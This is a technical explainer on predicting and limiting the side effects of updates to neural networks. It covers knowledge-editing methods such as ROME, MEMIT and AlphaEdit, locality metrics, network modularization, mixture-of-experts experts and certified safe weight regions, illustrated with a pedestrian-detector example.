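AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) replaces the penalty with a constraint. It estimates the null space of the protected keys, meaning the directions orthogonal to all of them, and allows updates only there. If the null space were exact, Δkⱼ would be zero for every protected key. But AlphaEdit also works from a finite sample of keys, so the guarantee is only approximate, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out. ROME treats the new fact as a hard constraint, AlphaEdit treats the old facts as one, and MEMIT allows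 some error in both.

The first results suggested that a fact could be edited with limited side effects. Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, then asking about similar subjects and checking whether the model still preferred the true answer to the inserted one. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, preferred the true answer on 83.0% of these questions before editing, 78.9% after ROME, and 10.3% after plain fine-tuning. After MEMIT had inserted 10,000 false facts into the same model, the figure was 73.7%.

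### What protection does to an unlisted key

A layer with two inputs and one output shows what the preservation term can and cannot do. The edit must change the layer's two weights so that the output rises by 1 at the key (1, 0). The engineer first protects no other keys, then protects (0.8, 0.6), and finally applies MEMIT's formula with λ = 1 to protect both (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1).

| Key | No protection: change (1, 0) | Protect (0.8, 0.6): change (1, −4/3) | Penalty on both: change (0.68, −0.24) |
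|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edit | +1 | +1 | +0.68 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | +0.8 | 0 | +0.40 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1.33 | −0.24 |

Without protection, the edit also shifts (0.8, 0.6) but not (0, 1). Protecting (0.8, 0.6) prevents that shift, but (0, 1) then shifts by −1.33, a larger change than the edit itself, because the calculation limits side effects only for the listed keys. If both keys are listed, no change can meet all three conditions, so the penalty produces a compromise that achieves only part of the edit and part of the protection.

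The damage grows as the edited and protected keys become more alike. Let d be the cosine between them, which is 0.8 here. Keeping the protected output fixed requires a weight change at least 1/√(1 − d²) times as long as it would be without protection. This ratio is 1.67 in the example and 7.1 at d = 0.99, where the shift at (0, 1) would be −7. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* proves a general version of this limit. Keys in a real network have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for an update that avoids the protected keys, but there are also many more unprotected directions that the update could disturb.

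*Moir* (2026) shows the same problem at full size. It ran AlphaEdit for up to 20,000 edits with protected keys from two sources. On Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test, fell to near zero when the keys were sampled from Wikipedia text. Wikipedia probably contains little that resembles arithmetic or program code, which may explain the drop. With keys from the paper's own sampling method, both scores stayed close to the unedited model's. The choice of keys made hardly any difference on two other model families, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

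### Editing a behavior

Some behaviors fit the key-and-value scheme. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) contains more than 1,200 edits to moral judgments, such as one that makes a model describe cheating on an exam as "creativity" rather than "dishonesty". Other behaviors have no subject to serve as a key and no replacement answer. For example, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a model from reciting passages of its training text (*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*).

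A feed-forward block sums its neurons' contributions. Each contribution is an activation, which depends on the input, multiplied by an output vector, which is part of the weights. Earlier methods silenced a neuron entirely, which also removed everything else it contributed. Hakimi and colleagues instead change the output vector so that the neuron stops promoting the next word of the passage, using a least-squares calculation that penalizes changes to the neuron's effect on every other word.

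This protects the other words in the vocabulary but not the other inputs. The neuron uses its new output vector on every input that activates it, so the researchers could only measure locality, not guarantee it. After at most five vector updates per passage, 24.5% of the 634 passages that OLMo-7B could recite were still recoverable in at least one of 21 attempts, compared with 32.0% for the closest earlier method. An edit may therefore fail to suppress a behavior even on the target inputs.

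### Keeping the correction outside the weights

Memory-based editors leave the original weights unchanged and store each correction separately, with a rule for when to apply it. GRACE saves the model's internal activation for the edited question as a key. If a new question's activation lies within a set radius of a stored key, GRACE applies that key's correction. Otherwise, the model runs as before. SERAC, an older system, trains a classifier to detect questions within the scope of an edit and sends them to a second model.

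As with an adapter behind a switch, only inputs that trigger a correction can belong to the impact set. In the two-number example, suppose the editor stores the key (1, 0) with a radius of 0.5. The key (0.8, 0.6) is 0.63 away and (0, 1) is 1.41 away, so neither output changes. But if (0.8, 0.6) is the signal for a rewording of the edited question, the correction won't apply to that rewording. A radius of 0.7 would include it, along with every other question whose signal is that close. To find those questions, an engineer has to run the model on stored questions, as with a trained router.

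*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of editor after 1,000 sequential edits. The table gives its percentages for Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact, the collection of false facts that Meng and colleagues created to test ROME.

| Editor | Where the correction is | Edited question | Rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Weights | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
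| GRACE | Outside | 100.0 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
| MELO | Outside | 90.1 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| SCAN | Outside | 100.0 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

GRACE preserved nearly all unrelated answers because it corrected almost nothing beyond the exact question edited. MELO, which stores small adapters and also triggers them by distance, handled more rewordings but preserved only about half of the unrelated answers, probably because its trigger fired far too often. SCAN did best in its developers' own tests. It uses an auxiliary network that represents each question by a few active features, and it applies a correction only when a new question activates features similar to those of the edited question.

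Results on images matter more for the pedestrian detector. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, tested four editors on models that answer questions about medical scans. Low-rank adapters fixed the reported mistake and similar ones, but broke many correct answers to other questions about the same scan. Memory-based editors preserved those answers better but often failed to apply a correction to a scan with several findings. The best radius for these editors also differed by orders of magnitude between models. The researchers attribute this to the models' internal signals, which all point in nearly the same direction, so unrelated medical concepts lie close together.

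If the manufacturer stored a correction for one misread e-scooter rider, it would therefore apply only to riders whose internal signals resemble that rider's. Covering all riders would take many stored examples or a wide radius, and a wide radius would start to relabel pedestrians.

### How researchers score locality

Most papers measure side effects with one of two scores. The first is the model's accuracy on questions unrelated to the edit, judged against the dataset's answers. The second, which Meng and colleagues used for ROME and MEMIT, is how often the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one when prompted about a similar subject. Neither score compares the edited model with the model before the edit.

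Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined the effect of this omission. They asked the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions sampled from ZsRE, a widely used set of factual questions. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset, so for the other two thirds, the score tests whether the model has kept knowledge it never had.

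Even correct answers rarely count, because scoring requires exact wording and "MIT" is marked wrong if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Within the 33%, the unedited model matched the expected text only 0.5% of the time. Many papers therefore use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct beginning of the answer and supplies only the next word. That makes the test too easy, since almost any model continues "Massachusetts Institute of" with "Technology". Llama scored 37.6% this way on questions it got wrong, compared with 40.6% on questions it got right.

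Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the strength of the preservation term, λ, by a factor of 10,000. A useful score should drop sharply as protection weakens. On CounterFact, exact-match accuracy stayed between 22.2% and 23.8%, and the score comparing true and inserted answers fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. On ZsRE, the teacher-forced score was higher after editing with the weakest protection (42.9%) than before any editing (38.5%).

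As a replacement, they compare the outputs of the old and new models directly on each question q that should be unaffected:

change(q) = d( f(q; θ), f(q; θ′) )

Here d is any measure of difference. This is the impact set from the pedestrian detector, except that it records how much the output changes instead of only whether it changes. One choice for d is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next word. Another, which is easier to interpret, is based on the overlap between each model's k most likely next words. If eight of the ten most likely words are the same, the overlap is 80%.

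In the same experiment, the KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552 as protection weakened, and the share of questions with the same most likely next word fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. On ZsRE, that share fell from 82.6% to 29.4%. The new measures also ranked ten editors in a similar order on both datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.10 for the old scores.

AlphaEdit looked as local as MEMIT under the old scores, but under the new ones it had altered more. On ZsRE, it kept the most likely next word for 32.6% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. WISE, a memory-based editor, kept the most likely next word in 97.7% of cases on CounterFact, but only 18.0% of its edits had taken effect, so a locality figure means little without the success rate.

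*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) also criticizes the old score, because it ignores changes in answers that were already wrong before the edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editor it tested did worse when the model had to write its answers without teacher forcing. Meng and colleagues had themselves warned in 2022 that the ZsRE score was a poor detector of damage. The new measures also have limits. They check only the first word of each answer and only the questions in the sample, but researchers who compared outputs automatically after ROME edits found drift in topics that nobody had listed.

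### Some related facts should change

Editing one fact should sometimes change others, so a before-and-after comparison shouldn't always show everything else unchanged. If a football player moves to another club, his league and coach may change as well, while his nationality stays the same. Researchers call these related changes ripple effects. An edit can fail by leaving the old coach in place when he should have changed, or by altering the player's nationality.

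ROME's own examples include both kinds of failure. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine, a false claim that wasn't part of the edit. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a question about Seattle's best-known landmark, which requires a second edit.

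*Revisiting Ripple Effects* measured both failures on GPT-J, using a benchmark that lists which related facts each edit should change and which it should leave unchanged. Averaged over five editors, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. This second rate was 65.9% for ROME and 71.2% for AlphaEdit, even though AlphaEdit has stricter protection against such changes.

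On the same model, ROME had lost only about 4 points on questions about similar subjects. The way it chooses keys helps explain the gap. GPT models process text from left to right, so the signal at the end of a name is the same whatever question follows. A new value stored under "Pierre Curie" is therefore retrieved for any question that follows his name, including one about his nationality, while a question about another physicist has a different key. ROME includes a term meant to preserve the model's general representation of the subject, but it evidently isn't enough.

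The two failures are also hard to fix separately. Across the five editors, facts that should have stayed the same broke more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key or to one another. Facts that should have changed followed the edit best when the keys were moderately far apart, because it is difficult to store different new values for very similar keys in one matrix. The paper's method plans new values for the edit and its related facts together, and rejects the edit if the planned values no longer produce the right answers. The method improved measures of both propagation and preservation by at least 7.0%.

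Any such method needs a list of what should change, so someone still has to do the work that traceability does in ordinary software. For the e-scooter requirement, the manufacturer would have to decide whether someone pushing a scooter on foot is a rider. That decision determines whether a changed label on those images is intended or spillover, and comparing outputs can't settle it.

### Thousands of edits

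Small side effects add up over many edits. If each edit shifts some unrelated output by 0.01, the total shift after 1,000 edits is about 0.3 when the directions are random and 10 when they are all the same.

AlphaEdit's developers reported almost no loss of general ability after 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) largely confirmed that AlphaEdit avoids the sudden collapse seen with ROME and MEMIT, then continued to 10,000 edits. Several scores declined steadily after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, although one model, GPT-J, recovered almost fully after a dip.

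Other experiments found damage much sooner, and it depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Edits with AlphaEdit | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | Locality 74.5% | Liu, Zhong and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 | Locality 32.6% | Liu, Zhong and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 3,000 | Locality 15.8%, general ability down from 62.1 to 25.5 | Jeong and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,000 | Locality 0.1%, general ability down from 54.8 to 17.5 | Jeong and colleagues |

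The last two rows come from *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), where general ability is the average of five standard tests. The paper's own editor uses fine-tuning, but stops raising the probability of the new answer once it reaches 85%. It also penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all the other words. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, locality was 44.8% and general ability was 60.8, but the edits transferred less well to rewordings than AlphaEdit's did (47.4% compared with 59.4%). Jeong and colleagues state that their method reduces the accumulated damage but does not eliminate it.

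Edits can also cause damage that locality scores and knowledge tests don't measure. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) gave edited models documents about unedited facts. The edits changed how the models chose between the document and their own memory, and this could happen despite a good locality score. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

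Two studies offer explanations. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly while AlphaEdit made 10,000 edits to a Llama 3 model. The directions hardly moved at first, but by the end their similarity to the originals had fallen below 0.3, where 1 means unchanged, and the model's general ability had declined as well. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's internal signals are very faint in some directions, so an edit that is small in absolute terms can be large relative to the signal there. These directions also move as edits accumulate, so a forecast based on the original model underestimates the damage. Checking one edit therefore gives an engineer little evidence about the same edit applied after 500 others.

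### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If causal tracing worked reliably, it would be valuable for change impact analysis because it would link a requirement to particular weights, a link that is currently missing. In 2022, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL worked best at the location tracing had identified, in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name.

Later evidence is divided on whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the two are largely unrelated. In its own trials, tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text differently from GPT. The traced layers and the best layers to edit agreed almost perfectly in one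 model (a correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in the other (0.33). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that process speech, edits were better and more specific in the places where the traced effect was strongest.

A successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. Liu and colleagues changed layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, and 97.4% of the edits worked. Jeong and colleagues changed only layer 22 of the same model, and 99.7% worked. Some researchers edit without first tracing where the fact is stored. Ripa and Davies, for instance, used a software library's default layer.

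The choice of layer still affects how far a change spreads. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained adapters on only the early, middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The model learned new facts best in the late layers, later than ROME's account would suggest. For new words, training only the early layers worked nearly as well as training all of them, and the model correctly withheld the new word in 68.0% of cases where it didn't apply, compared with 39.7% after training all layers. But it was 44 percentage points worse at using the word in new contexts. An edit confined to certain layers may therefore miss inputs that the new requirement was meant to cover.

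## Can a network be split into modules that contain a change?

A programmer can rewrite all the code for path prediction in the planner, and as long as it returns the same regions in the same time, the brake decision can't change. If some regions change, the rewrite can affect the rest of the planner only through those regions. This works because the interface is the only way out of the module, and what passes through it is documented.

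A trained network has parts too, such as layers, filters and attention heads, but they pass numbers to each other without a written specification of what those numbers mean. The detector's tenth layer learned to work with whatever the ninth layer produced during training, so retraining the ninth layer can make the tenth layer's output wrong.

Software engineers looking for modules therefore started at the output, where the numbers do have an agreed meaning. A classifier returns one score for each class. If engineers could separate the weights behind each score, each class would have its own module that takes an image and returns that class's score.

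### Cutting up a trained network

Pan and Rajan first tried splitting a network into modules in 2020, using fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan, 2021) extended the method to convolutional networks, which slide filters across their input.

To build a module for the class "cat", the method runs cat images from the training set through the network and removes every unit that stays at zero for all of them. The remaining network tends to classify every image as a cat, because the units that signal other classes are gone. The method therefore runs a similar number of images from other classes and restores some of the units they activate. With 200 classes and 1,000 cat images, it uses about five images from each other class. It then averages the output weights of all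 the other classes into a single "not a cat" score. A filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so Pan keeps those weights and records the positions where the module can ignore the filter's output.

All the modules process each image and vote on its class. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the voting modules were on average 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the intact network, and 6.7 points less accurate in the worst case.

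However, the modules were not very separate. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, report that modules from the original 2020 method for fully connected networks, not Pan's later version, keep 76.21% of the weights. Two modules that each keep 76% of a network must share at least 52% of its weights, because 76 + 76 − 100 = 52. Most edits to one module would therefore also change the other.

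In *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to networks that read text one word at a time and use the same weights at every step. Units in these networks are rarely at exactly zero, so the team removed units that responded more strongly to other classes, up to 20% of all units. Decomposing the networks lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on average. But the overlap between a module and the whole network was about 0.82 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number in either set. The team describes the modules as significantly different from the original, although each one still contains most of the network.

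### Training a network to come apart

Qi and colleagues argue that a network trained in the usual way was never meant to separate, so they build the separation into training. Their method attaches a small extra network to each filter layer. For each image, it produces a mask, a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each filter, and multiplies the filter's output by that number. Training then minimizes:

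loss = classification error + α · (1 − mask similarity within classes) + β · (mask similarity between classes)

Similarity is the cosine between two masks, and α and β are weighting factors. The second term is small when all cat images use the same filters, and the third is small when cats and trucks use different ones. After training, a class's module keeps the filters that more than 90% of its training images use. On four combinations of small networks and datasets, modules kept an average of 14.6% of the filters, compared with 56.8% for CNNSplitter, which splits a network into modules after training. Accuracy was 1.1 points lower than with standard training.

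These percentages count only filters. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) counted all the weights in one such network and found that each module kept 52.2% of them. The masks don't cover the fully connected layers, so every module gets a complete copy of those layers.

Ngo and colleagues' own method, MODA, needs no masks. It works on the activations, the numbers that each layer's units produce, and adds three terms to the classification error:

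loss = classification error + α · L_affinity + β · L_dispersion + γ · L_compactness

The affinity loss falls as images of the same class produce more similar activations, and the dispersion loss falls as images of different classes produce less similar ones. The compactness loss is the average total activation, so minimizing it pushes the activations of unneeded units towards zero. Training took about a third longer than usual, and average accuracy was almost the same (83.7% compared with 83.9%).

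Ngo and colleagues also reported that recombining the masked modules of Qi and colleagues cuts accuracy by more than 40%. In their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the recombined modules averaged 47.9%, compared with 95.2% for a standard network and 94.5% for MODA's modules. Qi and colleagues intend their modules to be trained further after recombination. They add a new output layer and train the recombined model for about five more passes over the data, which brings it within 0.8 points of the original on average. Ngo and colleagues left this step out to judge the modules themselves. The lower figure still matters for change impact analysis, because the extra training can alter modules that nobody meant to change.

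MODA's modules can be very small, depending on the network and the images. The last column of the table is the overlap divided by the module size, or roughly the share of a module's weights that a second module also uses. ImageNet100R contains larger photographs from 100 classes.

| Network and images | Module size (% of network) | Overlap of two modules (% of network) | Share of a module that another also uses |
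|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 52% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 68% |
| VGG16, ImageNet100R | 8.8 | 7.7 | 88% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet100R | 98.2 | 97.4 | 99% |

The 1.4% overlap in the first row is significant because it is about half of each module. In the last row, each "module" is nearly the whole network. Modules share weights mostly in the early layers, which detect edges and textures that every class needs. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, pairs of modules shared more than 99% of the weights in the first three filter layers and less than 0.15% in the last three. A change confined to those last three layers would barely alter the other modules' weights, while a change to the early layers would affect every class.

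### Separate weights and a shared decision

Suppose the manufacturer could build the pedestrian detector from three modules with no weights in common. For the image of the man with the umbrella, the pedestrian module gives a score of 2.0, the e-scooter module 1.5 and the cyclist module 0.5. The detector reports the class with the highest score, so it reports a pedestrian. The manufacturer then replaces the e-scooter module with one that recognizes riders better, and the new module gives this image 2.1. The detector now reports an e-scooter rider, although the pedestrian module and its score have not changed.

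Separate weights don't give separate behavior when the final step compares the modules' outputs. They do limit how the answer can change. The pedestrian and cyclist scores stay the same on every image, so no answer can switch between those two classes. Every changed answer must switch to or from "e-scooter rider". Write s for the old e-scooter score, s′ for the new one and m for the higher of the other two scores. Ignoring ties, the impact set is:

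I = { x : m(x) lies between s(x) and s′(x) }

Here m is 2.0, which lies between 1.5 and 2.1. Engineers who have stored the old scores can find the affected images in their collection by running only the new module. A proof that the new score never differs from the old by more than 0.3 would also be enough to rule out a change for this image, because the gap was 0.5.

Even this limit fails if the code turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with the softmax formula. The pedestrian then starts with a probability of 0.55. If a new e-scooter output scored 1.9, he would still have the highest score, but his probability would fall to 0.47 and a confidence threshold of 0.5 would discard him.

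The manufacturer could avoid the comparison by giving each module its own threshold and combining the yes-or-no outputs in hand-written code. Adding an e-scooter module then couldn't change the pedestrian module's output on any image. When both outputs are yes, the code would apply a fixed rule, such as choosing the cycling profile. The worst new error would again be braking too early.

### What happened when researchers replaced modules

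Pan replaced one class's module at a time with a module from a more accurate network. On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy rose from 78.6% to between 79.2% and 80.9%. Across three datasets, 24 of 30 replacements kept or improved overall accuracy. But overall accuracy doesn't show which answers changed. If 30 answers in 1,000 become right and 30 others become wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the impact set contains at least 60 images.

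Pan also simulated repairing a real failure. Google's photo app had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla, and Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan trained a network with classes for people and gorillas, then replaced its gorilla module with one from a better-trained network. Accuracy over all 202 classes rose from 26.0% to 27.2%. Pan concludes that replacing modules can solve the problem, but the published figures don't show whether the repaired network still mislabelled people.

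Replacing modules worked less well in the recurrent networks, where accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points. Most of the loss came from modules taken from a network with a different kind of output, which lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average. Imtiaz and colleagues mention hiding changes inside a module as a possible future benefit but did not test it.

Ngo and colleagues replaced modules in weak networks with modules from strong ones. Because the two networks' scores were on different scales, they also trained a small calibration layer that takes all the scores and adjusts them. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.0 points on the replaced class and by 3.5 on the others, so the effects were not confined to the replaced class. In one case, a new deer module raised accuracy by 24.0 points on deer and by 10.2 on the other five classes, mainly because the network stopped mistaking other things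 for deer. In other cases, accuracy on the remaining classes fell by up to 0.7 points. The calibration layer also removes the limit from the three-module example, because it can change the order of two scores whose modules were not replaced.

### A test of whether a network can be split

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether a given trained network can be split at all. They compare the split network with the original on the 20% of test inputs where the two highest scores are closest, since these answers change most easily. A split passes only if the two networks disagree on at most 10% of these inputs, any two components have a Jaccard index of at most 0.5, and each component is at least 30% smaller than the original network.

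The team froze each network's weights and learned which units to remove for each class. The language model BERT passed when it sorted encyclopedia texts into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.36. It failed on news articles in four categories, with 21.3% disagreement. Two image networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, failed in every configuration because their components either overlapped heavily or changed the original answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be decomposed and image models can't, but BERT passed only one of its two tasks. The image results suggest that a change to a pedestrian detector would be hard to confine to one module.

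Even in the successful case, the worst component on its own disagreed with the original on 51% of the close inputs. The assembled network did much better because the other components' scores compensated. They might no longer compensate after a component is replaced, and Lee and colleagues did not replace any.

### Experts in large language models

Many large language models already have separate parts called experts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for each token (a word or part of a word) and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Command A+, an open model from Cohere, has 128 experts and sends each token to 8 of them. It also has one additional expert that processes every token.

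Suppose engineers retrain one of the 128 experts and change nothing else, including the router. If none of a text's tokens reach that expert, the model processes the text exactly as before. The texts that do reach it are therefore an upper limit on the impact set, as with an adapter behind a switch. This limit may be too wide to help, because one affected token can change the answer when later layers combine information from different tokens. If the router chose experts evenly and independently, a token would reach a given expert in a given layer with probability 8/128, or 6.25%, and a text of 100 tokens would avoid that expert with probability 0.9375¹⁰⁰, about 0.2%. Real routers don't choose evenly, so engineers would have to count how often stored texts use the expert.

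The limit would be tighter if each expert handled a distinct subject. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested this on Command A+. The team recorded where the router sent tokens and fixed its map of the model's apparent specialization before switching experts off. The apparent modularity "mostly dissolves", in the words of the paper's title.

Developers can instead train experts for particular subjects from the start. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), each expert learns one domain, such as mathematics or code, and a method called BAR merges them into one model. Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the code score by 16.5 points, while scores in the other domains were "essentially unchanged". Upgrading the mathematics expert gave a similar result, with a gain of 13.0 points. This is close to the test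 an engineer needs, but the scores are averages for whole domains, so individual answers may have improved or worsened. BAR also retrains the router after each upgrade, which could send any token to different experts. The results therefore show stability only on the chosen tests and put no limit on the effect on other inputs.

*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) avoids retraining the router. Its method, DUME, stores statistics for each domain and calculates the router from them with a formula. To add or remove an expert, engineers add or subtract its statistics and recalculate. The experts also have some weights outside their own blocks, which the method can combine by averaging. If D experts have an average weight θ̄, removing expert d gives:

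θ̄_new = (D · θ̄ − θ_d) / (D − 1)

For example, if three experts have the values 1, 2 and 6 for one such weight, the average is 3. Removing the third expert gives (3 × 3 − 6) / 2 = 1.5, which is the average of 1 and 2, so none of its contribution remains. But every input uses the shared weight, which has moved from 3 to 1.5, so removing an expert exactly doesn't preserve the model's other behavior.

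*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can later remove. The method first counts how often the router selects each expert on harmful text and on general text, and ranks the experts by the difference. In a hypothetical example, one expert handles 60% of harmful tokens and 55% of general ones, and another handles 30% and 2%. The method picks the second because the first is used heavily on both kinds of text. It copies the chosen experts and their router entries, and weakens the originals so that they don't compete with the copies for harmful tokens. Training then moves the knowledge into the copies. The method is designed to remove a capability, not revise it. Weakening the originals also loses some of their general computation, so the preparation itself can affect ordinary text.

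### Choosing where a capability goes during training

Gradient routing controls which weights each training example may update. A developer could let e-scooter images update only a reserved block of weights and let all other images update the rest. Researchers have mainly tested whether deleting the reserved block removes a capability. If the manufacturer later retrained only that block for a new e-scooter rule, the other weights would stay fixed. But the block would still take part in the calculation for every image, as an adapter does when nothing switches it off, so retraining it could also change the results for images without e-scooters.

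Training sometimes localizes a capability without such controls. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a toy model with three attention heads that has to learn three features. If the weights start at random values of a very small size α, gradient descent leaves each feature almost entirely in one head, and the other heads' contributions to that feature never exceed a constant times α⁴. Each feature is equally likely to end up in any of the heads, independently of the others, so the probability that the features end up in three different heads is only 6/27, or 22%. In the other 78% of cases, at least two features share a head, and replacing that head would affect every feature in it. The theorem doesn't cover what happens when somebody changes a feature after training.

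In weight-sparse networks, training holds most of the weights at zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Researchers have used these networks mainly to explain how a small model performs a task, but they would also allow something like program slicing. An engineer could start at an edited weight and follow the remaining connections to find every unit the edit can influence. These units form the slice, and outputs outside it could not change on any input. But the slice grows quickly. If each unit feeds four units in the next layer, a change to one unit can reach 4 units after one layer and 1,024 after five. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, the slice could then contain every unit from that layer on, much as a program slice can contain the whole program when all the statements depend on one another.

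## Can an update be proved to preserve earlier requirements?

A slice through a sparse network covers every input, but most networks are too densely connected for the slice to stay small. Other methods produce a certificate, a computed proof that every model or input in a stated set satisfies a stated property. A certificate over a set of weights can cover future updates, but it usually concerns an average over many images. A certificate over a set of inputs covers each input individually, but so far only in small regions or for small networks. A certificate about the update itself proves limits on how the weights changed, but doesn't prove how the network now behaves.

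### A safe region for the weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region around the current weights in which the network still meets its requirement. They call this region a locally invariant domain. A connected set of weights T that contains the current weights θ is such a domain if:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here x is an image, y is the right answer, and φ is a score where lower is better. E is the average over the whole population of images, not only the stored ones. In the experiments, φ measures errors, so δ = 0.1 means an accuracy of at least 90%. If the current network meets the requirement, the set containing only θ is a valid domain, but it allows no update, so the researchers look for the largest domain they can find.

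The search covers only boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. Interval bound propagation checks a box by running each image through the network with ranges in place of single numbers. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 2 and 1, with a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 on the first and between −0.6 and −0.4 on the second. Its sum then lies between 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. If the next weight also lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the resulting score lies between 1.08 and 1.98. If no other class can score above 1.0, every network in the box gives this image the same label. The check takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

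For each image, the calculation compares the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible scores of the others. If the right class's lowest score is still the highest, no update inside the box can make the network misclassify that image. Engineers could therefore check whether the image of the man with the umbrella passes this test. The share of images that pass is a lower bound on the sample accuracy of every network in the box.

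The search for a large box maximizes this expression, in which λ sets the penalty for breaking the requirement:

size of the box + λ · (δ − worst-case error)

The search alternates between adjusting the limits of the box and adjusting λ, which rises when the worst-case error exceeds δ. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses the probability of the correct class as a smooth substitute. A final check uses the true accuracy.

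Once the box has been computed, the manufacturer can fine-tune with any data and any training method, then move each weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit. For example, if training raises a weight to 1.3 and its upper limit is 1.1, the manufacturer sets it back to 1.1. To protect several earlier requirements, engineers compute a box for each and keep the weights inside the overlap. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that regulators have shown interest in approving updates in advance, which such a guarantee could support.

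A large box isn't necessarily useful, because the search tends to give wide ranges to weights that hardly matter and to leave the decisive ones almost fixed. In one experiment, a network trained to recognize two handwritten digits had to learn two more while keeping its weights inside the box, and it reached only 20% accuracy on the new pair. The researchers then used a small sample of the new task to find the weights that mattered most for it, fixed the other 82.5% and searched for a box again. Accuracy on the new pair rose to 73% on average, although it varied widely between runs. For the detector, this would mean collecting some e-scooter images before computing the box.

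### How many images the certificate needs

The definition concerns all images, but engineers have only a sample. If they draw N images independently from the population, the worst-case error on the sample must be lower than δ by at least this margin:

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

Here β is the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong. For β = 0.01, the margin is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1.5 points with 10,000. Certifying an accuracy of 90% therefore requires a worst-case accuracy on the sample of at least 94.8% with 1,000 images, or 91.5% with 10,000.

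This formula assumes that the images played no part in choosing the box. The search widens the box until the images it uses only just pass, so new images would probably do worse. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for evaluation data held out from training, but their pseudocode uses the same dataset to train the network and to fit the box. A sample used to choose the box can't also certify it with this margin. Engineers should compute the worst-case error of the finished box on a second sample. The result then holds for every network in the box at once, including any later trained on the second sample.

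Certifying several boxes on the same sample also requires a larger margin. The researchers save boxes at intervals during the search and choose among them later. With 20 boxes and 1,000 images, the margin grows from 4.8 to 6.2 points.

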